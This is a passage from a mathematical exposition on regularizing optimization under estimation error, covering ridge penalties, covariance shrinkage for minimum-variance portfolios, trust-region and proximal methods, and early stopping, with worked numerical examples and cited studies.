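Ridge has no such guarantee relative to truncation. Dhillon and colleagues construct a problem in which one direction is somewhat steeper than the rest and contains all the gain, while the many others contain only noise. In one version, the steep direction has curvature 10 and a true coefficient of 11, and a thousand others have curvature 1 and true coefficients of zero. Truncation keeps only the steep direction. A ridge penalty strong enough to suppress the noise in the other thousand also shrinks the useful coefficient, and even at the best λ, ridge's expected loss is about 127 times that of truncation.

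On two real datasets, Dhillon and colleagues found that truncation stayed within the factor of four and often did better than ridge. They had to use coefficients from a regression on all the data in place of the true ones, so this comparison is less certain than the proof.

Truncation requires the eigenvectors of H, whereas a ridge penalty only adds λ to each diagonal entry. Truncation is also abrupt, because if an estimated curvature moves from just below the threshold to just above it, the choice in that direction jumps from the anchor to the unregularized optimum.

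Neither method can detect whether a flat direction contains a worthwhile gain. If the true optimum of the flat coordinate were 10 instead of 1, staying at the anchor would give up a gain of 5, as much as is available in the steep direction. Truncating the flat direction or penalizing it heavily would then be a serious mistake.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Research on regressions with more coefficients than observations seems to contradict the existence theorem. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from gene activity. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the prediction error was clearly lowest at some positive λ. With all 3,116 genes, the error for five of the ten measurements was lowest at the smallest λ they tried. In a simulation with 64 observations and 1,000 correlated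 predictors, the best λ was −150. A negative λ rewards distance from the anchor, and the solution stays well defined only if the magnitude of λ is small compared with the objective's existing curvature.

When there are more coefficients than observations, the objective is perfectly flat in some directions, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm solution. The coefficients therefore stay at the anchor in every perfectly flat direction, even as the penalty vanishes.

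Predictors that vary little also restrain the coefficients. Kobak and colleagues prove that adding many columns of random numbers to a dataset, with variances that sum to λ, has the same effect as a ridge penalty of strength λ. The random columns can fit whatever residuals r the real predictors leave, with coefficients whose squared length is about ‖r‖²/λ. The minimum-norm solution therefore minimizes ‖β‖² + ‖r‖²/λ, where β is the vector of coefficients on the real predictors. Multiplying this by λ gives the ridge objective, ‖r‖² + λ‖β‖².

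In the simulation, the thousand predictors have one direction of high variance, which contains all the information about the outcome, and 999 directions with a variance of 1 each. Together, those 999 directions act roughly like a penalty of 1,000, which is slightly too strong, and the explicit penalty of −150 offsets part of it. With fewer than about 600 predictors, this implicit penalty was no longer too strong, and the best λ was not negative.

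The absorbed noise often doesn't spoil predictions for new cases, and Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) explain why in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*. When there are very many low-variance directions, a new case has almost nothing in common with the old cases in those directions, so the noise absorbed there hardly affects the prediction for that case.

The existence theorem does not apply here because its proof starts from an unbiased solution, to which a small penalty adds almost no bias. The minimum-norm solution is already biased toward the anchor, so a small penalty can add bias in proportion to λ, which may outweigh the reduction in error.

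Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, work out the sign of the best λ as the numbers of coefficients and observations grow together. When there are more coefficients than observations, the best λ is negative if the noise is low and the true coefficients are largest in the directions where the predictors vary most, but it turns positive as the noise increases. If the true coefficients are largest where the predictors vary least, it is positive even without noise. With fewer coefficients than observations, the best λ is never negative.

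A later experiment supports the explanation that the built-in penalty is too strong. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) repeats one of the tests by Kobak and colleagues on real data and compares a negative λ with multiplying the minimum-norm solution by a constant greater than 1. Both beat the minimum-norm solution, and multiplying did slightly better. Anyone adding a penalty to a problem of this kind should therefore include λ = 0, and possibly negative values, among the settings to test on new data.

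## Shrinking an estimated covariance matrix

A ridge penalty can be applied to any curvature matrix. If the matrix is estimated from data, another option is to correct the estimate before optimizing. The standard example is the minimum-variance portfolio, which needs no return forecasts, so all of its errors come from the estimated curvature.

### The minimum-variance portfolio

A portfolio weight is the share of an investor's money in one asset. The weights sum to one, and a negative weight means that the investor has borrowed and sold the asset (a short position). The variance of an asset measures how widely its return varies around its average, and the volatility is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two assets is positive if their returns tend to be above average at the same times. A covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, and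 a portfolio with weights w has variance w'Σw.

An investor who wants the lowest variance maximizes −½w'Σw, so the curvature matrix H is Σ itself. With weights that sum to one, the solution is

w = Σ⁻¹1/(1'Σ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones.

Nearly identical assets create a flat direction, like the two coffee brands. Ovalle, Laird and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios*, consider two assets with volatilities of 0.99 and 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds only the first asset. If the first asset's volatility were 1.01, the best portfolio would have 99.5% in the second. An estimate from 63 days of returns typically gets the ratio of the two volatilities wrong by 1.8%, so the computed portfolio keeps switching between the assets. In a simulation with daily updates and no short positions, purchases and sales together averaged 14% of the portfolio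 a day. These errors affect the variance much less, since the variance of an equal split is only 0.5% above the minimum. But with many assets there are many flat directions, and the losses add up.

### How sampling spreads out the eigenvalues

The usual estimate of Σ is the sample covariance matrix S, which averages the products of past returns. Suppose there are 50 uncorrelated assets with a variance of 1, so that Σ is the identity matrix and every eigenvalue is 1. With 100 observations, a typical off-diagonal entry of S is wrong by only 0.1. Yet the eigenvalues of S range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so its condition number is about 34 instead of 1.

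These limits come from a formula that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967. For p uncorrelated assets with unit variance and n observations, both large, the sample eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². Even with a hundred observations per asset, they run from 0.81 to 1.21. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (El Karoui and Kösters, 2018) points out that if p grows with n, every entry of S can converge to its true value while the eigenvalues stay wrong.

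The reason is the optimizer's curse. The largest eigenvalue of S is the highest sample variance among all portfolios whose squared weights sum to one, and the smallest eigenvalue is the lowest, so both are extreme partly by chance. If there are more assets than observations, some portfolio has a sample variance of zero, so S has no inverse.

This explains why Michaud describes the optimizer as an error-maximizer. In Schmelzer and Hauser's account of his argument, the computed portfolio lines up with the eigenvectors that noise affects most, those with the smallest eigenvalues. In the example, the position in the direction with the smallest sample eigenvalue is multiplied by the inverse of that eigenvalue, which is nearly 12 instead of 1.

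### Predicted and realized risk

For normally distributed returns with a known mean, we can work out the damage exactly by treating the portfolio problem as a regression.

1. Start from any portfolio whose weights sum to one. Every other such portfolio adds some combination of p − 1 trades, each of which buys one asset and sells another for the same amount.
2. Choosing the trades that minimize the sample variance is the same as regressing the starting portfolio's return on the returns of the p − 1 trades. The variance that remains is the residual variance.
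3. The fitted coefficients absorb some noise, so the residual variance in the sample is on average only (n − p + 1)/n times the true minimum.
4. On new data, the errors in the coefficients add variance. The expected result is (n − 1)/(n − p) times the true minimum.

With p = 50 assets and n = 100 observations, the predicted variance is 0.51 times the true minimum and the realized variance is 1.98 times, so the investor bears about twice the predicted volatility. For large matrices, the two factors approach 1 − p/n and 1/(1 − p/n). When p/n is small, the predicted variance is about as far below the true minimum as the realized variance is above it. The gap between predicted and realized variance is therefore again about twice the loss, which is the excess of realized variance over the minimum.

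The true covariance matrix Σ doesn't appear in either factor. Its conditioning doesn't affect the harm in proportion to the minimum, because the errors in S are smaller in the directions where Σ has smaller eigenvalues. The proportional harm depends instead on the number of observations per asset.

Real returns differ from this model. El Karoui and Kösters warn that the usual random-matrix formulas rely on strong assumptions about the shape of the data. Multiplying each day's returns by a random factor, as in a market with calm and turbulent days, can change the results even when the covariance matrix stays the same.

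### The Ledoit–Wolf estimator

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, proposed a weighted average of the sample matrix and a multiple of the identity:

(1 − s)S + s m I

where m is the average variance of the assets and s, the shrinkage weight, lies between 0 and 1. The best s is the one that brings this average closest to Σ. To measure closeness, write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A, divided by p.

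1. The error of the weighted average is (1 − s)(S − Σ) + s(mI − Σ).
2. S is right on average, so the product of the two terms averages out. The expected squared error is (1 − s)²β² + s²α². Here β² is the expected value of ‖S − Σ‖², the estimation error, and α² is ‖Σ − mI‖², the variance of the true eigenvalues around their mean.
3. This is lowest at s = β²/(α² + β²).
4. The denominator equals the expected value of ‖S − mI‖², the total dispersion of the sample eigenvalues around m.

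The best weight s is therefore the fraction of the dispersion due to estimation error. If Σ is the identity, all of the dispersion is error, so s is 1 and the estimator returns the identity.

The formula contains Σ, but both parts of the fraction can be estimated without it. The total dispersion can be estimated directly from S. Because S is an average of n matrices, one for each observation, β² can be estimated like the squared standard error of a mean, by dividing the variance of these matrices around S by n. Ledoit and Wolf cap this estimate at the total dispersion so that s never exceeds 1. Without assuming a particular distribution of returns, they prove that the result is as accurate as the best possible weighted average when p and n grow together.

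Using this estimator is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty on the portfolio weights. Dividing the weighted average by 1 − s gives S + λI, with λ = sm/(1 − s), and this rescaling doesn't change the portfolio because its weights must sum to one. The penalty grows with the weights' distance from zero. Among weights that sum to one, equal weights are the closest to zero, so the penalty pulls the portfolio toward them.

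Suppose 25 of the true eigenvalues are 0.5 and 25 are 1.5, and that the equal-weight portfolio draws equally on both groups. The table gives the realized variances for normally distributed returns, scaled so that equal weighting has a variance of 1. The lowest attainable variance is 0.75. (The last column uses a large-matrix approximation of the kind that El Karoui and Kösters derive, with the best value of s.)

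| Observations | Shrinkage weight s | Equivalent λ | Variance using S | Variance using the shrunk matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 10.25 | no unique solution | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 2.05 | 1.49 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With 100 observations, optimizing with the sample matrix is much worse than not optimizing, while the shrunk matrix captures about a third of the available gain. The weight s minimizes the error of the matrix rather than the variance of the portfolio, but the difference hardly matters here, since the best λ for the portfolio would lower its variance only from 0.915 to 0.911.

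### When the identity is a poor target

The identity is a much worse target for stocks, because most of them move with the market. Suppose 50 assets each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The true matrix then has one eigenvalue of 25.5, for the market as a whole, and 49 eigenvalues of 0.5. With 100 observations, the estimation error β² is 0.63, but the large eigenvalue raises the true dispersion α² to 12.25, so s is only 0.05. Shrinkage raises the smallest sample eigenvalue from about 0.04 to 0.09, still far below the true value of 0.5. The realized variance of the portfolio is about 55% above the minimum, compared with 98% without shrinkage.

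Shrinkage works better when the target resembles the true matrix. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (Liu and Liu, 2025) lists several targets that researchers have used. The constant-correlation target keeps each asset's sample variance and replaces all correlations with their average. The single-index target derives each covariance from the two assets' sensitivities to one common factor, usually the market. In the example above, a constant-correlation target would be almost exactly right.

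These targets come from the same data as S, so they share some of its errors, which averaging can't remove. The best weight becomes a fraction whose numerator is β² minus the covariance between the errors of S and those of the target, and whose denominator is the expected squared distance between the two matrices.

The identity target also pulls the assets' variances together, which hurts if they differ. Ovalle and colleagues tested portfolio rules on 49 US industry portfolios from 1970 to 2026, after removing the market's influence and converting the returns to a momentum strategy. One rule weights each industry by the inverse of its estimated variance. With Ledoit–Wolf estimates from 98 months of data, its realized volatility was 30% higher than with the sample matrix. The rule ignores correlations, so the increase must come from pulling the variances together.

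Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample eigenvectors and corrects each eigenvalue separately. The ideal replacement for each sample eigenvalue is qᵢ'Σqᵢ, the true variance of the portfolio formed from the sample eigenvector qᵢ. Shrinkage toward the identity fits a straight line to these ideal values, and nonlinear shrinkage fits a curve. In the market example, the 49 small sample eigenvalues range from about 0.04 to 1.5, but the ideal value for all of them is close to 0.5. A curve can be flat over that range and still leave the large eigenvalue almost unchanged, which a straight line can't do.

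Since Σ is unknown, the curve must be estimated from the pattern of the sample eigenvalues and the ratio p/n. In *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf shrink the inverse eigenvalues toward two targets, with weights that are quadratic functions of p/n. One target dominates when p/n is moderate, and the other when it is high.

### Constraints that act as shrinkage

Many investors can't or won't hold short positions. This restriction works much like shrinkage, as a short derivation shows.

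1. With no negative weights allowed, the optimum satisfies Sw = ν1 + δ. The number ν belongs to the constraint that the weights sum to one. The entries of δ are zero for assets the investor holds, and zero or positive for the rest.
2. Define a new matrix S̃ = S − δ1' − 1δ'.
3. Because 1'w = 1 and δ'w = 0, multiplying gives S̃w = ν1 + δ − δ = ν1.

This is the optimality condition for a portfolio without the restriction. Forbidding short positions therefore gives the same portfolio as lowering some entries of S and then optimizing freely. The lowered entries belong to assets that would otherwise have negative weights, usually because their estimated covariances with other assets are high. An unusually high estimate is probably too high, so lowering it tends to correct the error.

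Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, used this result to explain why forbidding short positions often lowers risk, even though the true minimum-variance portfolio can contain large short positions when one factor dominates. The constraint is wrong in that case, but the reduction in estimation error often outweighs the harm. They also found that, once short positions are ruled out, the sample matrix performs as well as shrinkage estimators, factor models or estimates from daily data.

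That finding qualifies the advice in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2003) that nobody should use the sample matrix to optimize a portfolio. The advice is sound for an investor who can sell short, but for one who can't, that constraint already shrinks the matrix. In the industry data of Ovalle and colleagues, adding Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to a portfolio without short positions raised its realized volatility by 17% with a 98-month window and 12% with a 147-month window. The added shrinkage also cut trading by more than 60%, so an investor with high trading costs might still prefer it. Equalizing the variances did so much harm in this dataset that another shrinkage target might have done better.

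### Equal weighting and the choice of shrinkage

Equal weighting requires no estimates, so it is a natural test of whether optimizing is worthwhile. In an influential study, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal weights with a range of methods for reducing estimation error, using new data. The methods needed unreasonably long data histories to beat equal weights consistently, according to the summary in *The Dispersion Bias* (Goldberg, Papanicolaou and Shkolnik, 2017).

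This can happen in the example with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5, where the sample matrix needs about 200 observations to beat equal weights, or more than 16 years of monthly returns for only 50 assets. But the result depends on how much an optimized portfolio can improve on equal weights. In the industry data of Ovalle and colleagues, equal weighting had more than twice the volatility of the long-only minimum-variance portfolio, even though that portfolio was estimated from only 98 months of returns. Volatility presumably differed so much between industries that even a poor estimate was enough to identify which industries to avoid.

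Ovalle and colleagues also compared forms of shrinkage in simulated markets, where they knew the true covariance matrix. Their methods first sort the assets into groups by correlation, then replace the correlations within each group with one average and those between groups with another. For 100 assets, this reduces 4,950 correlations to roughly a dozen or two. The "direct" method optimizes with the simplified matrix. The "correlation-aware" method also adjusts the cutoff for leaving assets out, so that small errors don't move assets in and out of the portfolio. The "correlation-oblivious" method uses the groups but otherwise weights assets by inverse variance.

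The table shows averages over ten simulations with 100 assets, 200 past observations and 250 daily updates. Excess variance is the total over the 250 days, relative to the best portfolio without short positions. Turnover is the average daily trade as a fraction of the portfolio.

| Method | Excess variance, volatilities differ within groups | Turnover | Excess variance, volatilities equal within groups | Turnover |
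|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| Correlation-aware | 0.16 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| Correlation-oblivious | 10.69 | 0.009 | 3.19 | 0.012 |
| Sample matrix, no short positions | 0.83 | 0.037 | 2.51 | 0.098 |
| Equal weights | 107.02 | 0 | 16.72 | 0 |

When volatilities differ within a group, it is better to hold mainly the less volatile assets, and a method that ignores correlations spreads the money too widely. Ignoring correlations does less harm when volatilities are equal, and the paper's abstract recommends the method for this case as the best compromise between risk and stability. The simulation supports this only for turnover, because the method's excess variance is higher than that of the plain sample matrix and about four times that of the direct method.

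The simulated markets consisted of groups with constant correlations, which favors methods that assume this structure. In a second simulation, driven by common factors without predefined groups, all three methods still beat the sample matrix, and the correlation-oblivious one had the lowest excess variance in four of six configurations. So the ranking of the methods depends on more than whether volatilities are similar.

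### The objection that the eigenvectors are still wrong

Shrinking toward the identity changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Schmelzer and Hauser accept this limitation but argue that raising the small eigenvalues at least reduces the influence of the noisiest eigenvectors. Goldberg and colleagues reply that in a large stock portfolio the most harmful error is in the first eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

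Goldberg and colleagues study a market with one common factor and many more stocks than observations. The entries of the first eigenvector are proportional to the stocks' betas, their sensitivities to the market. Estimated betas contain noise, so they are more spread out than the true ones, an effect they call the dispersion bias. The optimizer uses the betas to cancel market risk, buying stocks with low betas and selling those with high ones. When the estimated differences between betas are too large, it makes too few of these trades, leaving market risk that the estimate doesn't show.

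Suppose there are 500 stocks, half with a beta of 0.8 and half with a beta of 1.2. The market has a volatility of 16%, and each stock has an additional independent volatility of 30%. The lowest-volatility portfolio has a volatility of 6.3%. If the estimated betas are 0.6 and 1.4, the computed portfolio has a predicted volatility of 3.5% and a realized volatility of 9.0%. Correcting the largest eigenvalue doesn't help, since even halving the estimated market variance only changes the realized volatility from 9.0% to 9.3%. Moving the estimated betas halfway to their true values, to 0.7 and 1.3, lowers it to 7.5%.

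Goldberg and colleagues therefore shrink the eigenvector itself, pulling the estimated betas toward a common value. They prove that some shrinkage toward that value almost certainly reduces the error when the number of stocks is large. Practitioners had used rule-of-thumb versions of this adjustment since the 1970s.

Gurdogan and Shkolnik extend the correction to several factors and to objectives with any known slope. In the one-factor case, their central quantity is the market exposure, under the true betas, of the portfolio that has no market exposure under the estimated betas. In the example this is 0.5. The harm grows with the square of this exposure, so bringing it to zero is enough, even if the estimated eigenvector is still wrong in other respects. They also prove that, with more than one factor, nobody can determine the angles between the estimated and true eigenvectors without very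 strong assumptions. Their correction avoids this problem by adjusting the eigenvectors only relative to the slope. The size of the adjustment depends on how large the leading sample eigenvalues are compared with the average of the rest.

The theory assumes that the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of assets, that the analyst knows the number of factors, and that the problem has no inequality constraints, so it doesn't cover portfolios that ban short positions. It also doesn't show how quickly the error disappears as assets are added, although the error stayed small in simulations.

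The objection also doesn't apply equally to all forms of shrinkage. Gurdogan and Shkolnik note that targets other than the identity do change the eigenvectors, though in ways that are hard to express in a formula. When the assets have similar variances, the first eigenvector of a constant-correlation target has nearly equal entries, so shrinking toward that target also pulls the estimated betas together.

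Liu and Liu's method is for assets that are all positively correlated. It rotates pairs of eigenvectors until each has at least a minimum component along the equal-weight direction, which raises the small eigenvalues and lowers the large ones. They tested it on ten datasets of 30 to 654 US stock portfolios, with monthly returns from 1969 to 2024. On average, realized risk was 10.52% lower than with linear shrinkage and 12.46% lower than with nonlinear shrinkage. The method was designed for data like these, with an average correlation above 0.5, so the gains may not carry over to individual stocks. Nonlinear shrinkage, though more flexible, apparently did no better than linear shrinkage here.

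## Limiting the step: trust regions and proximal methods

A ridge penalty grows with distance from the anchor x0 but does not limit that distance. If the estimated slopes at the anchor are ten times larger, the penalized choice moves ten times as far. In a trust-region method, the decision-maker instead picks a radius r and takes the point with the highest estimated value within distance r of x0.

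### How the radius determines the penalty strength

Write p for the move x − x0 and ĝ for the estimated slope at the anchor. The best move follows in four steps.

1. The estimated gain from the move is ĝ'p − ½p'Hp, and its gradient is ĝ − Hp. If the unrestricted optimum lies within the radius, it is the solution.
2. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary of the region. The gradient there must point straight outward, in the direction of p. If it pointed partly along the boundary, sliding that way would raise the estimated value without leaving the region.
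3. Therefore ĝ − Hp = λp for some λ ≥ 0, which gives (H + λI)(x − x0) = ĝ.
4. A larger λ makes the move shorter, so only one value of λ gives a move of length r.

Step 3 uses the same equation as a ridge penalty, except that the radius and the estimated slope now determine λ. Along a single eigenvector with curvature h, λ equals |ĝ|/r − h. With several eigenvectors, λ equals ‖ĝ‖/r minus a value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. A trust region is therefore a ridge penalty that gets stronger as the apparent gain increases.

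In the worked example with slope errors of +0.3, ĝ is (10.3, 0.4). A radius of 1 gives λ = 1.02 and the choice (0.93, 0.36), which has a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.45 for the unrestricted optimum. If both estimated slopes were ten times larger, λ would rise to about 93 and the move would still have length 1, whereas a ridge with λ fixed at 1.02 would give a move of length 10.

The method grew out of curve fitting. Levenberg (1944), in *A Method for the Solution of Certain Non-Linear Problems in Least Squares*, wanted to fit functions whose parameters enter nonlinearly. The standard method made a linear approximation around a starting guess and solved that problem exactly, but the solution could lie so far from the guess that the approximation no longer held and the fit got worse. Levenberg added the squared distance from the guess to the quantity he was minimizing, which adds a constant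 to the diagonal of the matrix. He proved that this "damped least squares" always improves the true fit if the damping is strong enough and the slope at the starting guess is not zero. The proof assumes that this slope is known correctly.

In *An Algorithm for Least-Squares Estimation of Nonlinear Parameters*, Marquardt (1963) noted that methods that solve the linear approximation in full can diverge, while methods that follow the slope become "agonizingly slow" after the first few steps. The Levenberg–Marquardt method moves between the two by adding λ to the diagonal. A small λ gives nearly the full step, and a large λ gives a short step down the slope.

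Moré and Sorensen (1981), in *Computing a Trust Region Step*, give exact conditions for a solution that hold for any symmetric matrix H, including one with negative eigenvalues. The equation in step 3 must hold, λ must be zero if the solution lies inside the region, and H + λI must have no negative eigenvalue. Their algorithm finds the λ for a given radius and averaged 1.6 iterations in their tests.

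They also dealt with what they call the hard case, in which the estimated objective curves upward along some direction and has no slope there. Suppose the curvatures are −1 and 1, the slopes are 0 and 1, and the radius is 1. Every λ above 1 gives a move shorter than 0.5, so the solution has λ = 1 and a second coordinate of 0.5. The first coordinate can be either 0.87 or −0.87, since both bring the total length to 1. Without a radius, this objective has no optimum, just as the covariance matrix with a negative eigenvalue leads an optimizer to hold an unlimited position.

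### A limit on the harm

A trust region guarantees that the true value falls at most ‖ε‖r below its value at the anchor. The proof is short.

1. The anchor lies inside the region, so the chosen point is at least as good as the anchor under the estimated objective.
2. The two objectives differ only in slope. The true gain is therefore the estimated gain minus ε'(x − x0).
3. The product ε'(x − x0) can't exceed the length of ε times the length of the move, which is at most ‖ε‖r. Since the estimated gain is zero or more, the true gain is at least −‖ε‖r.

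The curvature doesn't appear in the proof, so the guarantee holds however flat the objective is. It covers both systematic and random errors. The chosen point needn't be the exact optimum, as long as its estimated value is at least as high as the anchor's. An error E in the curvature matrix can add at most ½‖E‖r² to the harm, where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. The guarantee also holds for non-quadratic objectives if ‖ε‖ is defined as the largest slope error anywhere in the region.

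The worst case occurs when the estimated gain is close to zero and the true slope points the opposite way. The worked example is far from that case: with ‖ε‖ = 0.42 and a radius of 1, the true value could fall by 0.42, but it rises by 5.01 out of a possible 5.05.

The guarantee also gives a rule for choosing r. If ‖ε‖ is known to be about 0.42 and a fall of 0.1 is tolerable, r should be 0.1/0.42, or about 0.24. In the example, this radius yields a true gain of only 2.1, because it also shortens the well-supported move in the steep direction.

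A ridge penalty has a comparable guarantee. If H has no negative eigenvalues, the estimated gain from a penalized move of length d is at least λd². The true gain is then at least λd² − ‖ε‖d, which is never below −‖ε‖²/(4λ). If the slope error is ten times larger than expected, the possible harm grows tenfold with a trust region and a hundredfold with a ridge. A trust region is therefore safer when the size of the error is poorly known.

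### Checking each step against the true objective

In numerical optimization, a trust region usually limits one step in a longer search. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* describes the standard algorithm, which repeats the following steps.

1. Find the best point within the radius according to the estimated objective.
2. Evaluate the true objective there, and divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
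3. If this ratio is below ¼, cut the radius to a quarter. If it is above ¾ and the step reached the boundary, double the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise leave the radius alone.
4. Move to the new point if the ratio exceeds a small threshold, and stay put if it doesn't.

The table shows the algorithm applied to the worked example, starting with a radius of 1 and using an acceptance threshold of 0.1.

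| Step | Radius | Proposed point | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.93, 0.36) | 5.40 | 5.01 | 0.93 | Move, double the radius |
| 2 | 2 | (1.03, 2.35) | 0.57 | −0.05 | −0.09 | Stay, quarter the radius |
| 3 | 0.5 | (1.02, 0.85) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 | Move, quarter the radius |
| 4 | 0.125 | (1.03, 0.97) | 0.039 | −0.0001 | −0.003 | Stay, quarter the radius |

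The first ratio is high because nearly all the gain comes from the steep direction, so the error in the flat direction barely affects it. The error shows up in the second step, when little remains to gain in the steep direction. After the fourth step, the algorithm rejects every proposal, however small the radius. It ends at (1.02, 0.85) with a loss of 0.004, about a hundredth of the loss from optimizing the estimated objective outright.

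The algorithm never gets stuck like this in its usual setting, where the estimated objective is a local approximation with the correct slope at the current point. The approximation's error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step length, so a short enough step always has a ratio near 1. When the slope itself is wrong, the error shrinks only in proportion to the step length, as the predicted gain does, so the ratio approaches the true slope divided by the estimated slope. For a step from the anchor in the flat direction alone, this is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With an error of −0.3, the estimated slope is −0.2 and the ratio approaches −0.5, so the algorithm rejects every step. A ratio that stays low as the steps get shorter is a sign that the slope is wrong.

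All of this depends on step 2, which requires the value of the true objective. An engineer fitting a curve can compute the true fit at any point and uses the approximation only to save work, but someone with a misspecified objective can compute only the estimated objective. If they use that in step 2 instead, every ratio in the quadratic model is exactly 1, so every step passes the test and the algorithm keeps doubling the radius. In the example, it reaches (1.03, 4), the unrestricted optimum of the estimated objective, on the third step, so the test provides no protection.

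The ratio test therefore requires new judgments of the true value, such as a pilot study or fresh ratings by people who don't share the errors of the original ones. The number of judgments needed grows as the search proceeds. Suppose a single judgment has a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted gain has to be two standard errors from zero for the comparison to be informative. Checking the predicted gain of 0.57 in the second step then takes about 25 judgments of each point, and checking the gain of 0.039 in the fourth takes more than 5,000 per point.

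### Regions that are longer in flat directions

Standard advice on the shape of the region can also do harm when the slope is wrong. *Trust-Region Methods* recommends making the region short in directions where the objective changes rapidly and long where it changes slowly. This makes sense when the error comes from using a local approximation, which is likely to fail over shorter distances in the sensitive directions. But a slope error does the most damage in the flat directions, where the stretched region allows the longest moves.

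Levenberg mentions a variant that has this effect. It multiplies the diagonal entries of the matrix by a constant greater than 1 instead of adding a constant to them. In the worked example, where H is diagonal, this divides the whole unrestricted move by the same number. Bringing the flat coordinate from 4 down to 1 also brings the steep coordinate down to 0.26, and the true gain is only 2.3. Adding 0.3 to both diagonal entries also brings the flat coordinate to 1 but leaves the steep one at 1 as well. (That this is exactly the true optimum is a coincidence of the numbers.)

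### Why a moving anchor gives no lasting protection

The proximal point method solves a ridge-penalized problem again and again, each time using the previous solution as the new anchor. Starting from x0, it chooses each new point xₖ₊₁ to maximize

Û(x) − ½λ‖x − xₖ‖².

Martinet proved that the method converges in certain cases with a constant penalty. In *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, Rockafellar (1976) extended the result to a much larger class of problems and to steps solved only approximately, as long as the errors have a finite sum.

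The method is useful for a problem that is hard to solve but correctly specified. In the worked example, a penalty of λ = 0.9 makes each step easier to compute by lowering its condition number from 100 to about 11. Because the anchor moves, the penalty does not bias the final answer, and the iterates converge to the optimum of the function being optimized. If that function is the estimated objective, they converge to the wrong point.

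Each step covers a fraction h/(h + λ), the filter factor, of the remaining distance to the estimated optimum, and so multiplies that distance by λ/(h + λ). Rockafellar shows that the distance shrinks at least this fast for any objective whose curvature is at least h everywhere. After k steps, the combined filter factor is 1 − (λ/(h + λ))ᵏ, which approaches 1 in every direction with positive curvature.

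In the flat direction of the example, with λ = 0.9 and a slope error of +0.3, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the estimated optimum of 4 by 0.9, so the iterates are 4(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

| Steps | Flat coordinate | Estimated gain over x0 | True gain over x0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| 50 | 3.98 | 0.80 | −0.39 |

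The first step is exactly the ridge solution with λ = 0.9, and repeatedly solving the problem with a fixed anchor would keep the coordinate at 0.40. If the anchor moves, the third step happens to land close to the true optimum of 1. By the seventh step, the choice is worse than the original anchor, although the estimated gain has risen at every step.

A larger penalty only delays this. With λ = 9, the coordinate takes about 62 steps instead of 7 to pass 2, the point where the true gain becomes negative.

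The guarantee for trust regions weakens in the same way, because it limits the harm from each step only relative to the point where that step began. After k steps of radius r, the true value can be as much as k‖ε‖r below its starting value. Short steps alone therefore don't keep a search safe. The same is true of TRPO and PPO, reinforcement-learning algorithms that limit how far each update moves from the latest policy.

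The ratio test also moves the anchor, but only after a check confirms that the true value has improved. Moving the anchor without this check lets the same slope error act again at every step.

### Stopping early

The proximal iterates in the table did well as long as they were stopped after a few steps. The same is true of gradient ascent, which starts at the anchor and repeatedly moves by the current estimated slope times a step size a. Researchers have used early stopping as regularization since at least the 1970s, first for ill-posed problems and later for neural networks.

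Along an eigenvector with curvature h, each step of gradient ascent with step size a covers a fraction ah of the remaining distance to the estimated optimum. After k steps, the filter factor is 1 − (1 − ah)ᵏ. If the steps are small, this is close to 1 − e^(−ht), where t = ak. A ridge penalty with λ = 1/t has the filter factor ht/(1 + ht).

| ht | Filter factor, early stopping | Filter factor, ridge with λ = 1/t |
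|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The two agree closely in very flat directions, but in directions of intermediate curvature early stopping keeps up to 30% more of the move. No choice of λ makes them match in every direction.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) bounds how much this matters for regression. With infinitely small steps and λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the coefficients under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under ridge, whatever the predictors are. The proof shows that, in each direction, early stopping has less bias than ridge and lets through at most 1.3 times as much of the slope error, so the squared contribution of that error is at most 1.3², or 1.69, times as large. Weighting each direction by its curvature doesn't affect this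 argument, so the bound also holds for the loss used here if the slope errors average zero.

Ali and colleagues prove that the expected error under early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that under ridge if the true coefficients are equally likely to point in any direction and each method uses its best setting. The difference is usually smaller than this bound allows. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 predictors, the two methods' lowest errors differed by less than half a percent.

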